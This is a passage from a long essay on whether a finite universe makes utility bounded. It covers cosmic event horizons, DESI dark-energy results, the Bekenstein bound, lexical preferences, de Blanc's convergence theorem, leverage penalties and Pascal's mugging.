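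Calculating a figure also requires a view about which things are valuable. Someone who values happy lives can base the calculation on mass. Sandberg and Manheim divide the mass of the Milky Way and its surroundings, about 3×10^42 kilograms, by 70 kilograms per person and get 4×10^40 people, with nothing left for food or air. They use this number to argue that economies cannot grow forever. Growth of 2% a year for 100,000 years would multiply the world's output by 10^860. But if that whole mass became people who each produced $1 million a year, they would produce only about $4×10^51 in that time.

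That comparison assumes a limit on what each person can produce. Sandberg and Manheim accept that people may keep finding better ways to arrange the same matter, so in their general argument they count possible arrangements instead of kilograms. The resulting limit is far looser. The number of possible arrangements of the galaxy is so much larger than 10^860 that it alone could not rule out growth of that size.

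### How far a decision can reach

Space may go on forever, but expansion carries distant galaxies away, and light sent from here will never arrive at most of them. The event horizon is the boundary of the region that light leaving now can ever reach. Its present distance is

χ = c ∫ dt / a(t), taken from now to the end of time,

where *c* is the speed of light and *a*(*t*) is the scale factor, which measures how far apart distant galaxies are compared with today. In each interval d*t*, light covers a distance *c* d*t*. Dividing by *a*(*t*) converts that into today's distances, so the same stretch of travel counts for less as the universe grows. The horizon is finite if these shrinking contributions add up to a finite total.

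Whether they do depends on *w*, the ratio of pressure to energy density in whatever dominates the universe. For a constant *w* above −1, distances grow as time raised to the power 2/(3(1 + *w*)). The integral converges only if that power is greater than 1, which is equivalent to *w* < −1/3.

| What dominates | *w* | How distances grow | Farthest reachable distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation | 1/3 | *t*^(1/2) | no limit |
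| Matter | 0 | *t*^(2/3) | no limit |
| Borderline case | −1/3 | *t* | no limit |
| Slowly diluting dark energy | −2/3 | *t*² | finite |
| Constant dark energy | −1 | exponentially | finite |

The value *w* = −1/3 also separates slowing expansion from accelerating expansion. According to *The expanding universe* (2017), an observer in a universe containing only matter would eventually see objects at any distance, given enough time. The expansion of the actual universe has been accelerating for several billion years, which physicists attribute to dark energy, with *w* = −1 in the standard model.

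Sandberg and Manheim put the event horizon 14.5 billion light-years away. This is probably a little low and is close to the Hubble distance, where galaxies recede at the speed of light. *The picture of our universe* gives 16 billion light-years, and current measurements of the expansion rate and the density of matter give about 16.4 billion. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the horizon at a redshift of about 1.8, so most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field photograph are already beyond it. We can see light they emitted long ago, but nothing we send now could ever reach them.

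The larger distance encloses nearly 50% more matter, but the amount is finite either way. The reachable universe is 3% or 4% of the volume of the observable universe, which has a radius of 46.5 billion light-years. The reachable part contains roughly 4×10^52 kilograms of matter, most of it dark matter. If all of it were turned into 70-kilogram people, as Sandberg and Manheim imagined for the galaxy, about 6×10^50 people would be alive at once. More galaxies become unreachable as time passes, so anyone who sets out later will reach fewer.

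### How long it lasts, and how much it can hold

The limit on time comes from the heat death of the universe, after which no usable differences in energy remain. In the account Sandberg and Manheim follow, protons decay well before then, destroying all ordinary matter. Black holes evaporate later, leaving single particles too far apart to affect one another. Proton decay is a prediction, and Sandberg and Manheim grant that a world without it is conceivable.

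Things that matter may still exist after heat death. Given unlimited time, random fluctuations would occasionally assemble particles into a working brain with thoughts, and there would be infinitely many of these "Boltzmann brains". Sandberg and Manheim reply that nobody can influence which brains appear or what they experience. They allow one exception, for a decision that might destroy space-time, for instance by causing the vacuum to collapse into a lower-energy state. If Boltzmann brains matter morally, such a decision could have infinite stakes, even if we count only what it affects.

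For the number of states, Sandberg and Manheim use a bound that the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981. A sphere of radius *R* containing energy *E* can hold no more information than

2π*RE* / (ħ*c*),

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The reason, roughly, is gravity. Packing more information into a region takes finer variation in its physical fields, finer variation takes more energy, and enough energy turns the region into a black hole. For the reachable universe Sandberg and Manheim get 8.3×10^121 bits, and a rough check with current measurements gives the same order of magnitude. The number of possible states is 2 raised to that power, which written out would have about 2.5×10^121 digits.

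Multiplying a storage density by a volume, as Christiano's reader proposed, gives a much higher figure. A cubic centimetre can hold at most about 10^66 bits. Sandberg and Manheim also apply that density to the Milky Way early in their paper and get 10^134 bits, whereas the Bekenstein bound allows the galaxy only 2.5×10^106. The density can't be scaled up this way because the maximum number of bits depends on a region's surface area. Doubling a region's width multiplies its volume by eight but its surface area by four, which halves the greatest possible density. The galaxy's surface area allows roughly 4×10^111 bits, and the galaxy holds too little energy to reach even that.

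The Margolus–Levitin bound limits how fast anything can change from one distinguishable state to another. Sandberg and Manheim give the maximum as 6×10^33 operations per second per joule of energy. With finite energy and finite time, any possible history therefore has a finite number of steps.

These figures matter here only because they are finite, and the argument would work equally well if they were wrong by a factor of a billion. They don't measure value, since a bit recording the position of a dust grain counts as much towards the 8.3×10^121 as a bit in somebody's brain.

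### Goods that are infinitely better than others

Some people think that one good matters infinitely more than another. A negative utilitarian, for example, might hold that any world without suffering is better than any world with some. These preferences are called lexical because they work like the order of words in a dictionary, where later letters matter only if the earlier ones are the same. Sandberg and Manheim show that finite numbers are enough to represent such preferences in a finite universe, even though they seem to require infinite values.

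Sandberg and Manheim give an example with bananas and blueberries. Suppose someone always prefers a world with more bananas, regardless of how many blueberries each world contains, and uses blueberries only to break ties. If no more than nine blueberries can exist, we can give each blueberry 1 point and each banana 10, so that nine blueberries never make up for one missing banana. On the scale of the Milky Way, with half-gram blueberries, the maximum is about 6×10^45 blueberries (Sandberg and Manheim print half that number). A banana then needs to be worth slightly more than 6×10^45 points, which is still a finite value.

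The formula they publish for three goods contains a mistake. They rank A above B and B above C, let *M* be the greatest possible number of any one good, and set

U = N_C + N_B(*M* + 1) + N_A(*M*² + 1),

where each N is the number of units of that good. Take *M* = 9. One unit of C is then worth 1 point, one B is worth 10 and one A is worth 82. But nine Bs are worth 90, so the formula ranks them above a single A, and A was supposed to have strict priority. The number multiplying N_A should be (*M* + 1)², which is 100 in this case. With that correction the scheme is ordinary decimal notation: 2 As, 0 Bs and 7 Cs score 207, and no number of Bs and Cs, at nine or fewer each, can reach the next hundred. It extends to any finite number of goods by adding digits, so the mistake does no harm to the conclusion.

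Gambles create a more serious difficulty. If a banana is worth 10 points, an even chance of one is worth 5, so the agent would rather have six blueberries for certain. Someone who gives bananas strict priority would take the gamble. Raising the banana's value to 10,000 points fixes this example and makes even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a banana better than nine blueberries, but at one in ten thousand the blueberries are better again. For a chance *p* of a banana to beat nine blueberries, the banana must be worth more than 9/*p* points, and no finite number is large enough for every *p*.

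The scheme therefore reproduces lexical preferences among outcomes that are certain, but it reproduces them among gambles only if there is a smallest probability that an agent needs to consider. Sandberg and Manheim argue that there is. If they are wrong, the agent needs a list of numbers for each outcome, as Russell and Isaacs's aquarium visitor does.

Sandberg and Manheim also consider people who cannot compare bananas with blueberries. Such a person can still rank two blueberries and a banana above one blueberry and a banana. The finite argument then applies separately to each chain of bundles that the person can compare, so refusing to compare goods does not produce infinite value.

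### Whether dark energy is fading

The event horizon is finite only if the expansion keeps accelerating. In 2021, Sandberg and Manheim cited a measurement of *w* = −0.98 ± 0.06, well below −1/3, and said there was no evidence for or against *w* changing over time. There is now some evidence that it does, from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey in Arizona that is mapping tens of millions of galaxies to trace how fast the universe expanded at different times.

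The DESI team writes a changing *w* as *w*(*a*) = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*), where *a* is again the scale factor, equal to 1 today. For constant dark energy, *w*₀ = −1 and *w*ₐ = 0. Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, combined the survey with the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, and with a sample of exploding stars. They found *w*₀ = −0.821 ± 0.054 and *w*ₐ = −0.65 ± 0.20. This fits the data better than constant dark energy at 3.2σ, a deviation that chance would produce about once in 700 tries. Without the exploding stars, the preference drops to 2.7σ, or about once in 140 tries.

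Both numbers are lower than they used to be. In March 2025, the team had 3.1σ without the exploding stars and up to 4.2σ with them, depending on the sample, according to *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě* on the Czech news site Centrum.cz. Physicists normally require 5σ to claim a discovery. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), an analysis from the South Pole Telescope, finds that two of the three main samples now give less than 3σ. According to *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026), DESI's own data show no significant preference for changing dark energy, and the combined result departs from a constant mostly because of the microwave background. *Late Time Dynamical Dark Energy and the CMB-Distance Ladder Tension* (2026) calls the claims of changing dark energy fragile.

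Cosmologists disagree about this result. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as very convinced by it. George Efstathiou of Cambridge told Schilling that the DESI team has misinterpreted its data, and he is more confident of this than the team is that the result is not a fluke. The analysis of all five years of observations, expected in 2027, may settle whether the effect is real.

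If the change in *w* is real, it removes the horizon only if the acceleration stops permanently. A *w* that stayed at today's value of −0.82 would still give a finite horizon. A weakening of the acceleration, which *Revisiting cosmic acceleration with DESI BAO* (2025) suggests has already begun, would not be enough either. If we run Adame and colleagues' formula forward, *w* passes −1/3 when distances are about 1.75 times what they are now, some ten billion years from today, and keeps rising. Dark energy then thins out, matter dominates again, and the integral for the horizon grows without limit.

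However, that formula is a straight line fitted to the past, and nobody proposes it as a law for the distant future. If it is extended that far, *w* climbs to large positive values, which *ΛCDM* (2025) treats as surprising and as a shortcoming of the formula. Physical models are a better guide, and they give several different answers.

- *Thawing quintessence and transient cosmic acceleration in light of DESI* (2025) treats dark energy as a field that slowly changes. The model fits the data, its acceleration is temporary, and the integral for the event horizon diverges.
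- Ahmad, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Does DESI point towards transient cosmic acceleration?*, propose a model in which the expansion slows towards a standstill without ever reversing. That also leaves no finite horizon, since distances that never again accelerate grow at most in proportion to time.
- Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, find a 93.8% preference, within one particular model, for a future that may end in the collapse of the universe. Value would then be finite because time would run out.

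DESI cannot show that the reachable universe is infinite, because that depends on an integral over the whole future and DESI surveys only the past. But the finite horizon is also an extrapolation, because it assumes that dark energy will continue to behave as a constant. In several models that fit the current data, it does not. The second premise remains the standard expectation, although the evidence for it is weaker than it was in 2021.

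### Computing forever on a finite budget

Even without an event horizon, value would not necessarily be unlimited. Sandberg and Manheim point out that the settled region would still be finite at any given date, so a civilisation would have to last forever to gain unlimited resources. In 1979, the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested how a civilisation might do this.

Dyson's scheme relies on information processing using less energy in colder surroundings. A civilisation could hibernate while the universe cools, wake to think for a while, and then hibernate for longer. Suppose its first period of thought uses one unit of energy, and in each later period it does the same amount of thinking at half the previous temperature, using half as much energy. The total energy used is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which never exceeds 2 units, while the number of thoughts grows without limit.

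Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued in 2000 that this doesn't work in an accelerating universe. An event horizon gives off faint radiation at a fixed temperature, so the surroundings stop cooling. Each period of thought then needs a minimum amount of energy, so a finite store of energy allows only finitely many of them. If a civilisation tried to save energy by never correcting its errors, they would build up until it could no longer think.

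This answer depends on the same acceleration that DESI has put in question. If the acceleration ends for good, the horizon and its radiation disappear, and this objection to Dyson's scheme no longer applies. Sandberg and Manheim think indefinite settlement is improbable because several independent features of physics would all have to turn out differently than they expect. But two of the obstacles, the limited reach and the temperature floor, are not independent, since both would disappear if dark energy faded. Proton decay is a separate obstacle. A civilisation made of ordinary atoms couldn't hibernate while its own protons decayed, so it would need either stable protons or some other material to live in.

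### One universe with known physics

Besides restricting themselves to a single universe, Sandberg and Manheim assume that nothing travels faster than light. They say that faster-than-light travel would allow messages to the past, which would create worse problems for ethics than a limit on value does. They also assume that quantum mechanics does not force us to believe in many worlds.

Sandberg and Manheim answer the objection that physicists have often been wrong by pointing out that later theories have tended to add limits. Relativity, for example, ruled out the unlimited speeds that Newton's mechanics allowed, and quantum mechanics restricts what anyone can measure. This is a fair reason to expect some limits to survive, but it is weaker support for the horizon, which depends on the future behavior of dark energy as well as the form of the laws. Sandberg and Manheim also think it reasonable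 to give a very small but nonzero probability to physics that allows infinite value.

Sandberg and Manheim concede in their conclusion that any probability of their argument being wrong makes the expected value infinite. This raises Hájek and Smithson's objection to the finite bank again.

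## A universe that is finite but of unknown size

Hájek and Smithson's objection applies even to someone who is certain that the universe is finite but doesn't know its size. Suppose they give some probability to its containing one inhabited planet, some to two, some to three, and so on without end. Each of these possible universes has a maximum value, but there is no maximum across all of them.

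An agent's utility function has to rank every outcome that the agent thinks possible, because one gamble can mix outcomes from universes of different sizes. If the universe is certainly finite, each possible universe has its own limit, but bounded utility requires a single limit that holds for all of them. Sandberg and Manheim calculate a single figure for the reachable universe, 8.3×10^121 bits, but it depends on measurements and physical laws that they admit could be wrong. Anyone who gives some probability to different measurements or laws has to consider other limits, which may have no common maximum.

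### How fast probability falls as size grows

Whether this causes trouble depends on the probabilities. Suppose each planet is worth 1 util. In the example from the comments on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, there are exactly *n* planets with probability 1/2^*n*, and the expected utility is 2. Now suppose there are instead 2^*n* planets with probability 1/2^*n*.

| Step *n* | Probability | Planets, adding one each time | Contribution | Planets, doubling each time | Contribution |
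|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 4 | 0.25 | 16 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 10 | 0.01 | 1,024 | 1 |

Every universe in the table is finite. When the number of planets increases by one at each step, the contributions to the expectation shrink quickly. When it doubles, the numbers are those of the St. Petersburg gamble, so the expectation is infinite. This person faces that gamble without anyone offering it, because they are unsure how big the universe is.

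The expected number of planets is the sum, over every whole number *N*, of the probability that there are at least *N* planets. When planets increase by one, these probabilities are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which again gives 2. When planets double, the probability of at least *N* planets is never below 1/*N*, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. So for the expectation to be finite, roughly speaking, a tenfold increase in size has to make the probability fall by more than a factor of ten. Multiplying the planets by 1.9 at each step instead of 2 brings the expectation down to 19. But even adding only one planet at a time gives an infinite expectation if the probability of exactly *n* planets falls as slowly as 1/*n*².

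Uncertainty about dark energy can behave like the doubling case. In a universe with very little dark energy, cutting its density to a quarter roughly doubles the matter within reach and halves the temperature at which the surroundings stop cooling. A civilisation would then have twice the energy and need half as much for each step of computation, so it could perform about four times as many steps. The maximum number of steps is inversely proportional to the density, so it is finite for every density above zero but grows without limit as the density approaches zero.

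If errors in measuring the density follow a bell curve, then near zero each halving of the density doubles the maximum and halves the probability, so each halving adds the same amount to the expected maximum. That amount is extremely small because the measured density is about ninety standard errors above zero, but infinitely many equal amounts add up to infinity. Nobody has tested whether a bell curve is right so far from the measured value. The calculation shows only that an ordinary-looking assumption about error can produce an infinite expectation even if the universe is finite.

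### Christiano's list

One reply to the planet example is that it requires a very strange prior (the probabilities an agent starts with, before seeing any evidence), one in which things are less likely just because they are big. Christiano likewise thinks our actual beliefs resemble the doubling case. In comments on his post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022), he lists ways reality might hold far more life than it seems to and gives rough probabilities for them.

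- A civilisation might last extraordinarily long by computing reversibly. Erasing information costs energy, so a computer that never erased any could in principle run on almost none. Christiano gives this at least 5%, and thinks it would mean much more than 10^100 times as many happy lives.
- The resources that such a civilisation gathers early on might bring exponential returns. He gives this perhaps 1%, with a still larger population.
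- Space might be exponentially vaster than the part we can reach, with civilisations like ours in a large fraction of it. He gives this perhaps 20%.
- Every possible set of physical constants might be realised somewhere. He gives this perhaps 5%, and it could multiply any of the other populations by another 10^100.

A 5% chance of 10^100 times the ordinary number of lives adds 5×10^98 times that ordinary number to the expected total. The hypotheses can also be combined. Christiano thinks a factor of 10^1000 is less of a stretch once someone has accepted a factor of 10^100.

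The hypotheses favour different policies. If early resources bring exponential returns, humanity should hurry to settle other galaxies. If space is vast and full of civilisations, Christiano thinks that avoiding extinction matters more than speed. Suppose the list of hypotheses goes on forever, alternately favouring caution and speed, starting with caution. Each hypothesis is a tenth as probable as the one before but has 10^100 times as much at stake. We can pair each hypothesis that favours caution with the next one, which favours speed. The case for speed is 10^99 times stronger in every pair, so humanity should hurry. We can also set the first hypothesis aside and pair each one that favours speed with the next one, which favours caution. The case for caution is then stronger in every pair by the same factor. Only the pairing has changed, not the probabilities or stakes, as with the regrouped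 gambles in Christiano's formal proofs.

Christiano says that it was questions like the value of faster technological progress, and not the impossibility proofs, that turned him against unbounded utility.

If the list of hypotheses were finite, the one with the largest universe would determine the choice, which might be unattractive but would be consistent. The paradox requires an infinite list, and Christiano expects one because enormous numbers can have short descriptions. For example, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 3^3, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, 3^3^3^…, with that many 3s in it. Christiano thinks that some universes with 3↑↑↑3 people are only about 2^1000 times less likely than ours. Since 2^1000 has just 302 digits, that factor is negligible compared with the population.

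Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that the list diverges. Reversible computers still make errors, and correcting errors uses energy, so he expects the possible populations to run out somewhere, perhaps beyond 10^1000, unless modern physics is badly wrong. He also sees a pattern in known physics, where space and time may be infinite but most of space is out of reach and most of time comes after the useful energy has gone. He suggests that perhaps anything real avoids truly enormous numbers. He also doubts that value keeps pace with computing power, and he sets aside regions that nobody can reach, since they should not affect what anyone does.

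These are good reasons to find enormous populations unlikely, but expected utility is finite only if the probability falls fast enough as the population grows. Someone who gave each further factor of 10^100 a one-in-a-trillion chance would be very sceptical and would still have an infinite expectation. To avoid that, they would have to reduce the probability by more than a factor of 10^100 at each step. Soares's pattern might justify this if it is a law, but a pattern in one universe is weak evidence for a law about all possible ones. He offers it as a guess, and says he would reconsider bounded utility if reasoning about the cosmos still diverged without the assumptions he distrusts.

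Christiano's own solution is to care only slightly more about larger universes. He might care twice as much about a universe of size 10^30 as about one of size 10^20, but not 10^10 times as much. Within any one universe, he would still treat twice as much flourishing as nearly twice as good. This means an individual life counts for less in a big universe, which Soares finds counterintuitive and total utilitarians would reject.

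### De Blanc's theorem

One kind of idealised reasoner cannot avoid infinite or undefined expectations if its utility function is unbounded. It treats each possible world as a computer program that takes an action as input and returns an observation. It uses a universal prior, an idea from Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, which gives every program some probability and shorter programs more. De Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that, for a utility function a computer could calculate, this reasoner's expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded.

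Every world in his sum has a finite utility, but utilities can grow much faster than the length of their descriptions. *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with a prior probability that halves with each extra bit in a hypothesis's description. A promise of 10^100 lives is then worth less than one expected life if describing the situation takes more than 332 bits, which is plausible for a strange enough story. For a promise of a googolplex of lives, or 10 to the power of 10^100, the description would have to be about 3.3×10^100 bits long, even though the number itself can be written on one line.

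A commenter on Christiano's post sketches a short proof. It uses a world whose program picks a target utility at random, with the prizes and odds of the St. Petersburg gamble, then searches possible outcomes until it finds one at least that good. If utility has no upper limit, the search always succeeds. The program is short, so a universal prior gives it a reasonable probability, and any positive probability of an infinite expectation prevents the overall expected utility from being finite.

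De Blanc's proof does not use random worlds. He numbers all the programs and defines *B*(*n*) as the largest output that any of the first *n* produces. No computable function stays above *B* forever. If one did, a program could compute an upper bound on its own output and then return that bound plus one, which is a contradiction. For each program that produces an output, de Blanc constructs a world that agrees with everything observed so far and in which the agent's next action leads to an outcome worth at least that many utils. Because the construction is mechanical, the probabilities of these worlds have a computable lower bound, and *B*(*n*) exceeds 1 divided by that bound for infinitely many *n*. Infinitely many worlds therefore have a utility greater than 1 divided by their probability. Each contributes at least 1 util, positive or negative, to the sum, so the sum cannot converge.

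One reader proposed a counterexample to the theorem. He chose an infinite list of worlds, gave the *i*th a probability of 3/4^*i*, and capped the utility of any action in it at 2^*i* utils. Each world then contributes at most 3/2^*i*, so the expected utility is at most 3, even though utilities across the list are unbounded. The arithmetic is right, but the theorem requires the agent to consider every computable world that fits its observations, so the reader couldn't choose the list. For any world on his list, there is another that produces the same results for every action tried so far and different results for the rest. No evidence has ruled that world out, but the reader had implicitly given it probability zero. He conceded the point when another commenter constructed such a world.

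His attempt still shows what avoiding the theorem's conclusion would require. An agent can have an unbounded utility function and finite expected utilities if it assigns zero probability to hypotheses such as "the laws of physics hold on every day except one next October". Most people ignore that hypothesis, but ignoring it is different from being certain that it is false.

Another reader thought the theorem's importance was easy to overstate, because it requires a computable lower limit on the probability of each program, even though no general method can determine which programs ever produce an answer. An agent could avoid the theorem's conclusion if its probabilities fell faster than any computable function, but nobody could calculate how fast they fell. No real agent can compute a universal prior either, so the theorem doesn't describe anyone's actual beliefs. It does show that openness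 to every computable hypothesis, which seems like a virtue in a reasoner, is incompatible with computable unbounded utility.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the theorem to agents that act repeatedly and value whole sequences of perceptions. If such an agent's utility is unbounded in both directions, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. De Blanc considers the focus on perceptions the most questionable assumption, since it resembles caring about one's perceptions of family and friends but not about the people themselves. This version of the theorem does not cover an agent that values the world directly.

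De Blanc mentions other ways to keep expected utility finite. One is to use a utility function that no computer can calculate, such as the length of the shortest program that could generate the agent's perceptions. Perceptions whose shortest program is very long can come only from programs far down the list, so if the *n*th program has a weight of about 1/2^*n*, the expected utility is finite. This works for the same reason as adding one planet at a time, but it is hard to see why anyone would want that utility function. He also suggests considering fewer hypotheses, and says that bounding utility may be simplest.

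### Giving the largest sizes no probability

Someone who wants to keep counting lives one for one could choose a maximum size and give everything above it a probability of zero. All their expectations would then be finite. But evidence changes a probability by multiplying it, and zero multiplied by anything is zero. An agent that gave zero probability to a universe of more than 10^122 bits could never come to believe in a larger one, whatever it observed. This would already be a problem, since some of the models that fit the DESI data have no event horizon and so no such limit, and the agent would have to reject them before looking at the data.

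Setting the maximum much higher makes that mistake less likely, but the largest permitted sizes then dominate the expected value. If the doubling case stops after step 1,000, half of the expected number of planets comes from universes whose combined probability is about 1 in 2^500.

Soares prefers to leave such possibilities out of his everyday model, while accepting that he may adopt a different model tomorrow. He says this about infinite utilities and extends it to some of Christiano's enlarging assumptions. This approach avoids ruling them out permanently, but it gives no rule for when to change models, and the new model might have an infinite expectation.

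### Penalising influence over many people

Yudkowsky invented a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger claims to be running our universe as a computer simulation and offers to save a googolplex of lives in other simulations for five dollars. The economist Robin Hanson suggested treating a claim like this as improbable in proportion to the number of people it would let one person affect. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty.

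The reason is that few people can be in such a position. In a universe with *N* people, they cannot all control the fate of everyone. Yudkowsky allows up to ten people to share responsibility for any event and up to ten such events to determine each person's fate. A randomly chosen person then has at most a 100/*N* chance of controlling the fate of *N* people, so the expected number of people whose fate they control is at most 100, however large *N* is.

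The penalty does no harm at the scale of the visible universe. Suppose the future could contain 10^80 centuries of life and depends on the hundred billion or so humans who have ever lived. By Yudkowsky's reckoning, the prior probability of being one of those humans is about 10^−68. Overcoming this takes 226 bits of evidence, and looking around a room provides enough, since human eyes send the brain about a million bits a second.

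When the number is a googolplex, however, the victim in Yudkowsky's story answers that no experience could contain the 10^100 or so bits of evidence required, even after the stranger tears open the sky to prove his powers. A few days later, the victim's colleague discovers simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex of people. Humans today could prevent those people from existing by destroying themselves, so the equations would give us enormous influence. The penalty was meant to guard against swindlers, but it also forces the victim to reject the equations.

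Yudkowsky finds that the agent's actions can be more sensible than its beliefs. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely when the stranger is honest, the probability of saving *N* people rises from 1/*N* to a billion over *N*. The expected number saved is then a billion, so the agent should pay. That number depends on the strength of the evidence, not on how many people the stranger promises to save. But the agent pays while almost certain that paying is useless, which Yudkowsky finds suspicious.

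Yudkowsky says that in real life he would decide his prior had been wrong. The stranger could then argue that if a torn sky would change Yudkowsky's mind, he must already give the story more than a 1/*N* chance. Yudkowsky admits that refusing to pay in advance is inconsistent, but defends it by arguing that a mind with limited computing power cannot know everything its assumptions imply, and sometimes discovers a mistake only when the evidence arrives.

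*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* is more favourable to near-certainty. It treats refusing the mugger as obviously not irrational, and argues that the most promising justification is extreme confidence that he is lying or mistaken. It grants that the agent might still accept some long shots, and that later evidence could undermine this confidence.

A leverage penalty alone also doesn't make the sum converge. If, for every *N*, there is a 1/*N* chance of saving *N* people, each possibility contributes one expected life, and there are infinitely many possibilities. Yudkowsky therefore adds the usual complexity penalty. Each *N* then contributes only its complexity weight, and those weights add up to at most 1.

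Even the 1/*N* figure depends on a disputed rule for reasoning about one's own place in the world. *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior* compares two such rules. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if picked at random from some group of observers in the actual world, and the penalty follows if the group is suitable. Under the self-indication assumption, they reason as if picked from all possible observers, so a universe with twice as many people becomes twice as likely. The essay argues that, of the two, the second rule fits with valuing every life equally, but that it gives no answer when the expected population is infinite. If every planet has the same number of people, the planet example shows why. When each step adds one planet, reweighting the probabilities only raises the expected number of planets from 2 to 3. When each step doubles the number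 of planets, every step gets the same weight, and infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to 1.

Christiano thinks a leverage penalty is the wrong way to compare universes. It may be very unlikely that one person's choice decides the fate of 3↑↑↑3 people, and a penalty for this may explain why one shouldn't pay a mugger. But the penalty doesn't make an enormous universe any less likely. If a universe can hold 3↑↑↑3 people, they can all be in ordinary situations where each can save one life. If they all reason alike and so choose alike, 3↑↑↑3 lives depend on how people like them choose. The penalty doesn't apply here because none of them has unusual influence.

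### A smallest meaningful probability

Sandberg and Manheim argue that an agent can ignore probabilities too small for any evidence to overcome. They imagine Robert, who can have $1 for certain or a 10^−100 chance of $100 billion. If he takes the gamble and maximises expected utility, he must value the larger sum at least 10^100 times as much as the dollar. They argue that no evidence could persuade him that he had won. A bank statement could be a forgery or a mistake, and checking it twice adds almost nothing. Even if friends and newspapers agreed that he was rich, and all the evidence together favoured a win by 10^50 to 1, the probability of a win would still be only about 10^−50. Robert can work this out in advance, and Sandberg and Manheim find it absurd for him to choose something he could never believe had happened.

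Their general claim is that evidence is physical and so has a maximum strength. They generously set this maximum at odds of about 10^(4.3×10^122) to 1, where the first number is the number of possible quantum states of the visible universe. They call a prior meaningless for decisions if it is too low for even that much evidence to overcome.

If they are right, this completes the argument from a finite universe to bounded utility. Probabilities add up to 1, so only finitely many mutually exclusive hypotheses can each have a probability above a fixed minimum, and one of those must involve the largest universe. The fixed minimum is also the smallest probability that their treatment of bananas and blueberries needed.

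Robert's chance of winning, though, is far above their limit. Even one chance in a googolplex is above it. An event with a probability of 10^−100 can also be easy to believe. Anyone who tosses a coin 332 times sees a sequence that had about that probability, and has no trouble believing it. Robert's win is hard to believe because fraud and error are much more likely explanations for his evidence. How much more likely depends on the case.

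A limit this low would also leave Christiano's problem mostly unsolved. A universe with 3↑↑↑3 people and a probability of 1 in 2^1000 would easily pass, so the agent's decisions would depend on the largest universe that just passed. The agent would be consistent but would still ignore almost everything it believed likely.

Raising the limit creates other problems. Suppose Robert ignores any probability below 10^−100, and the probability of exactly *n* planets falls as 1/*n*². Each number above about 10^50 is then too improbable to count, but together those numbers have a probability of about 10^−50, which does count. Whether Robert ignores them depends on whether he lists them separately or as a group. Christiano points out that such a rule can also reverse preferences. Suppose Robert prefers a 10^−99 chance of some vast prize to a certain dollar. If he learns that he will get his choice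 only when an independent 1-in-100 event occurs, the chance of the prize drops to 10^−101 and he ignores it. He now prefers the dollar, although the event affects both options equally.

The limit on evidence also depends on the size of the universe, which the agent is unsure about. A larger universe could hold more records and provide stronger evidence. Sandberg and Manheim say that a probability is meaningless if no observations in any possible universe could overcome it, but they base their number on the visible universe. If possible universes have no common maximum size, the strength of evidence may have no common maximum either.

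Basing the limit on the observer would avoid this. Yudkowsky estimates that a century of human experience could never favour a hypothesis by odds of more than 10^(10^26) to 1. But people make choices about a future they will not live to see, and whoever does see it may be able to take in far more evidence than a human can.

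## Whether a very high limit changes any decision

If physics limits how much value any decision can produce, whether this changes what anyone should do depends on how high the limit is. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* poses a dilemma for people who think their utility is bounded. If the bound is low enough to affect practical choices, they seem insensitive to scope, as if they no longer noticed differences between large numbers. If the bound is so high that only arrow notation can express it, they will act exactly like people with no bound. The essayist replies that the bound is above anything one could hope for humanity, though not wildly above it, and that the essay was not a practical one.

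### The St. Petersburg gamble with a ceiling

Suppose the gamble pays in happy lives, the player values each life equally, and no prize can exceed 2^*n* lives. The gamble is then worth *n* + 1 lives, just as a ticket was worth $11 when the bank held $1,024 (2^10 dollars).

The reachable universe can store about 10^122 bits. If every life needs at least one bit, there can be at most 10^122 lives, or about 2^405. The gamble is then worth about 406 lives. But 10^122 bits can be in 2^(10^122) different states. If each state could be one unit better than the one before, the maximum would be 2^(10^122) units and the gamble would be worth about 10^122 units.

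"Physical limit" can mean a limit on how many good things can exist or a limit on how many ways the universe can be arranged. Total utilitarians can use the first, lower limit because they count lives. People who think the same matter could always be arranged better can use only the second, higher one, and even that assumes each state is better than the one ranked just below it by the same amount.

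The player would give up as many as 406 lives to play, mostly because of very unlikely prizes. The player has a 255/256 chance of winning 256 lives or fewer. Half of the expected utility comes from games that last more than 203 tosses, which have a combined probability of about 1 in 10^61.

### Pascal's mugging in a finite universe

The stranger who offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars is a milder version of the one in *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), who threatens to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he gets the money. Yudkowsky wanted a version of Pascal's wager with finite payoffs. One answer to the original wager is that there could also be a god who punishes belief, and that the infinite payoffs cancel because they are the same size. Finite payoffs cancel only if their probabilities match exactly, and with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, even a tiny difference in probability decides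 what to do. Most people would dismiss the threat, but Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to do this calculation would take it seriously.

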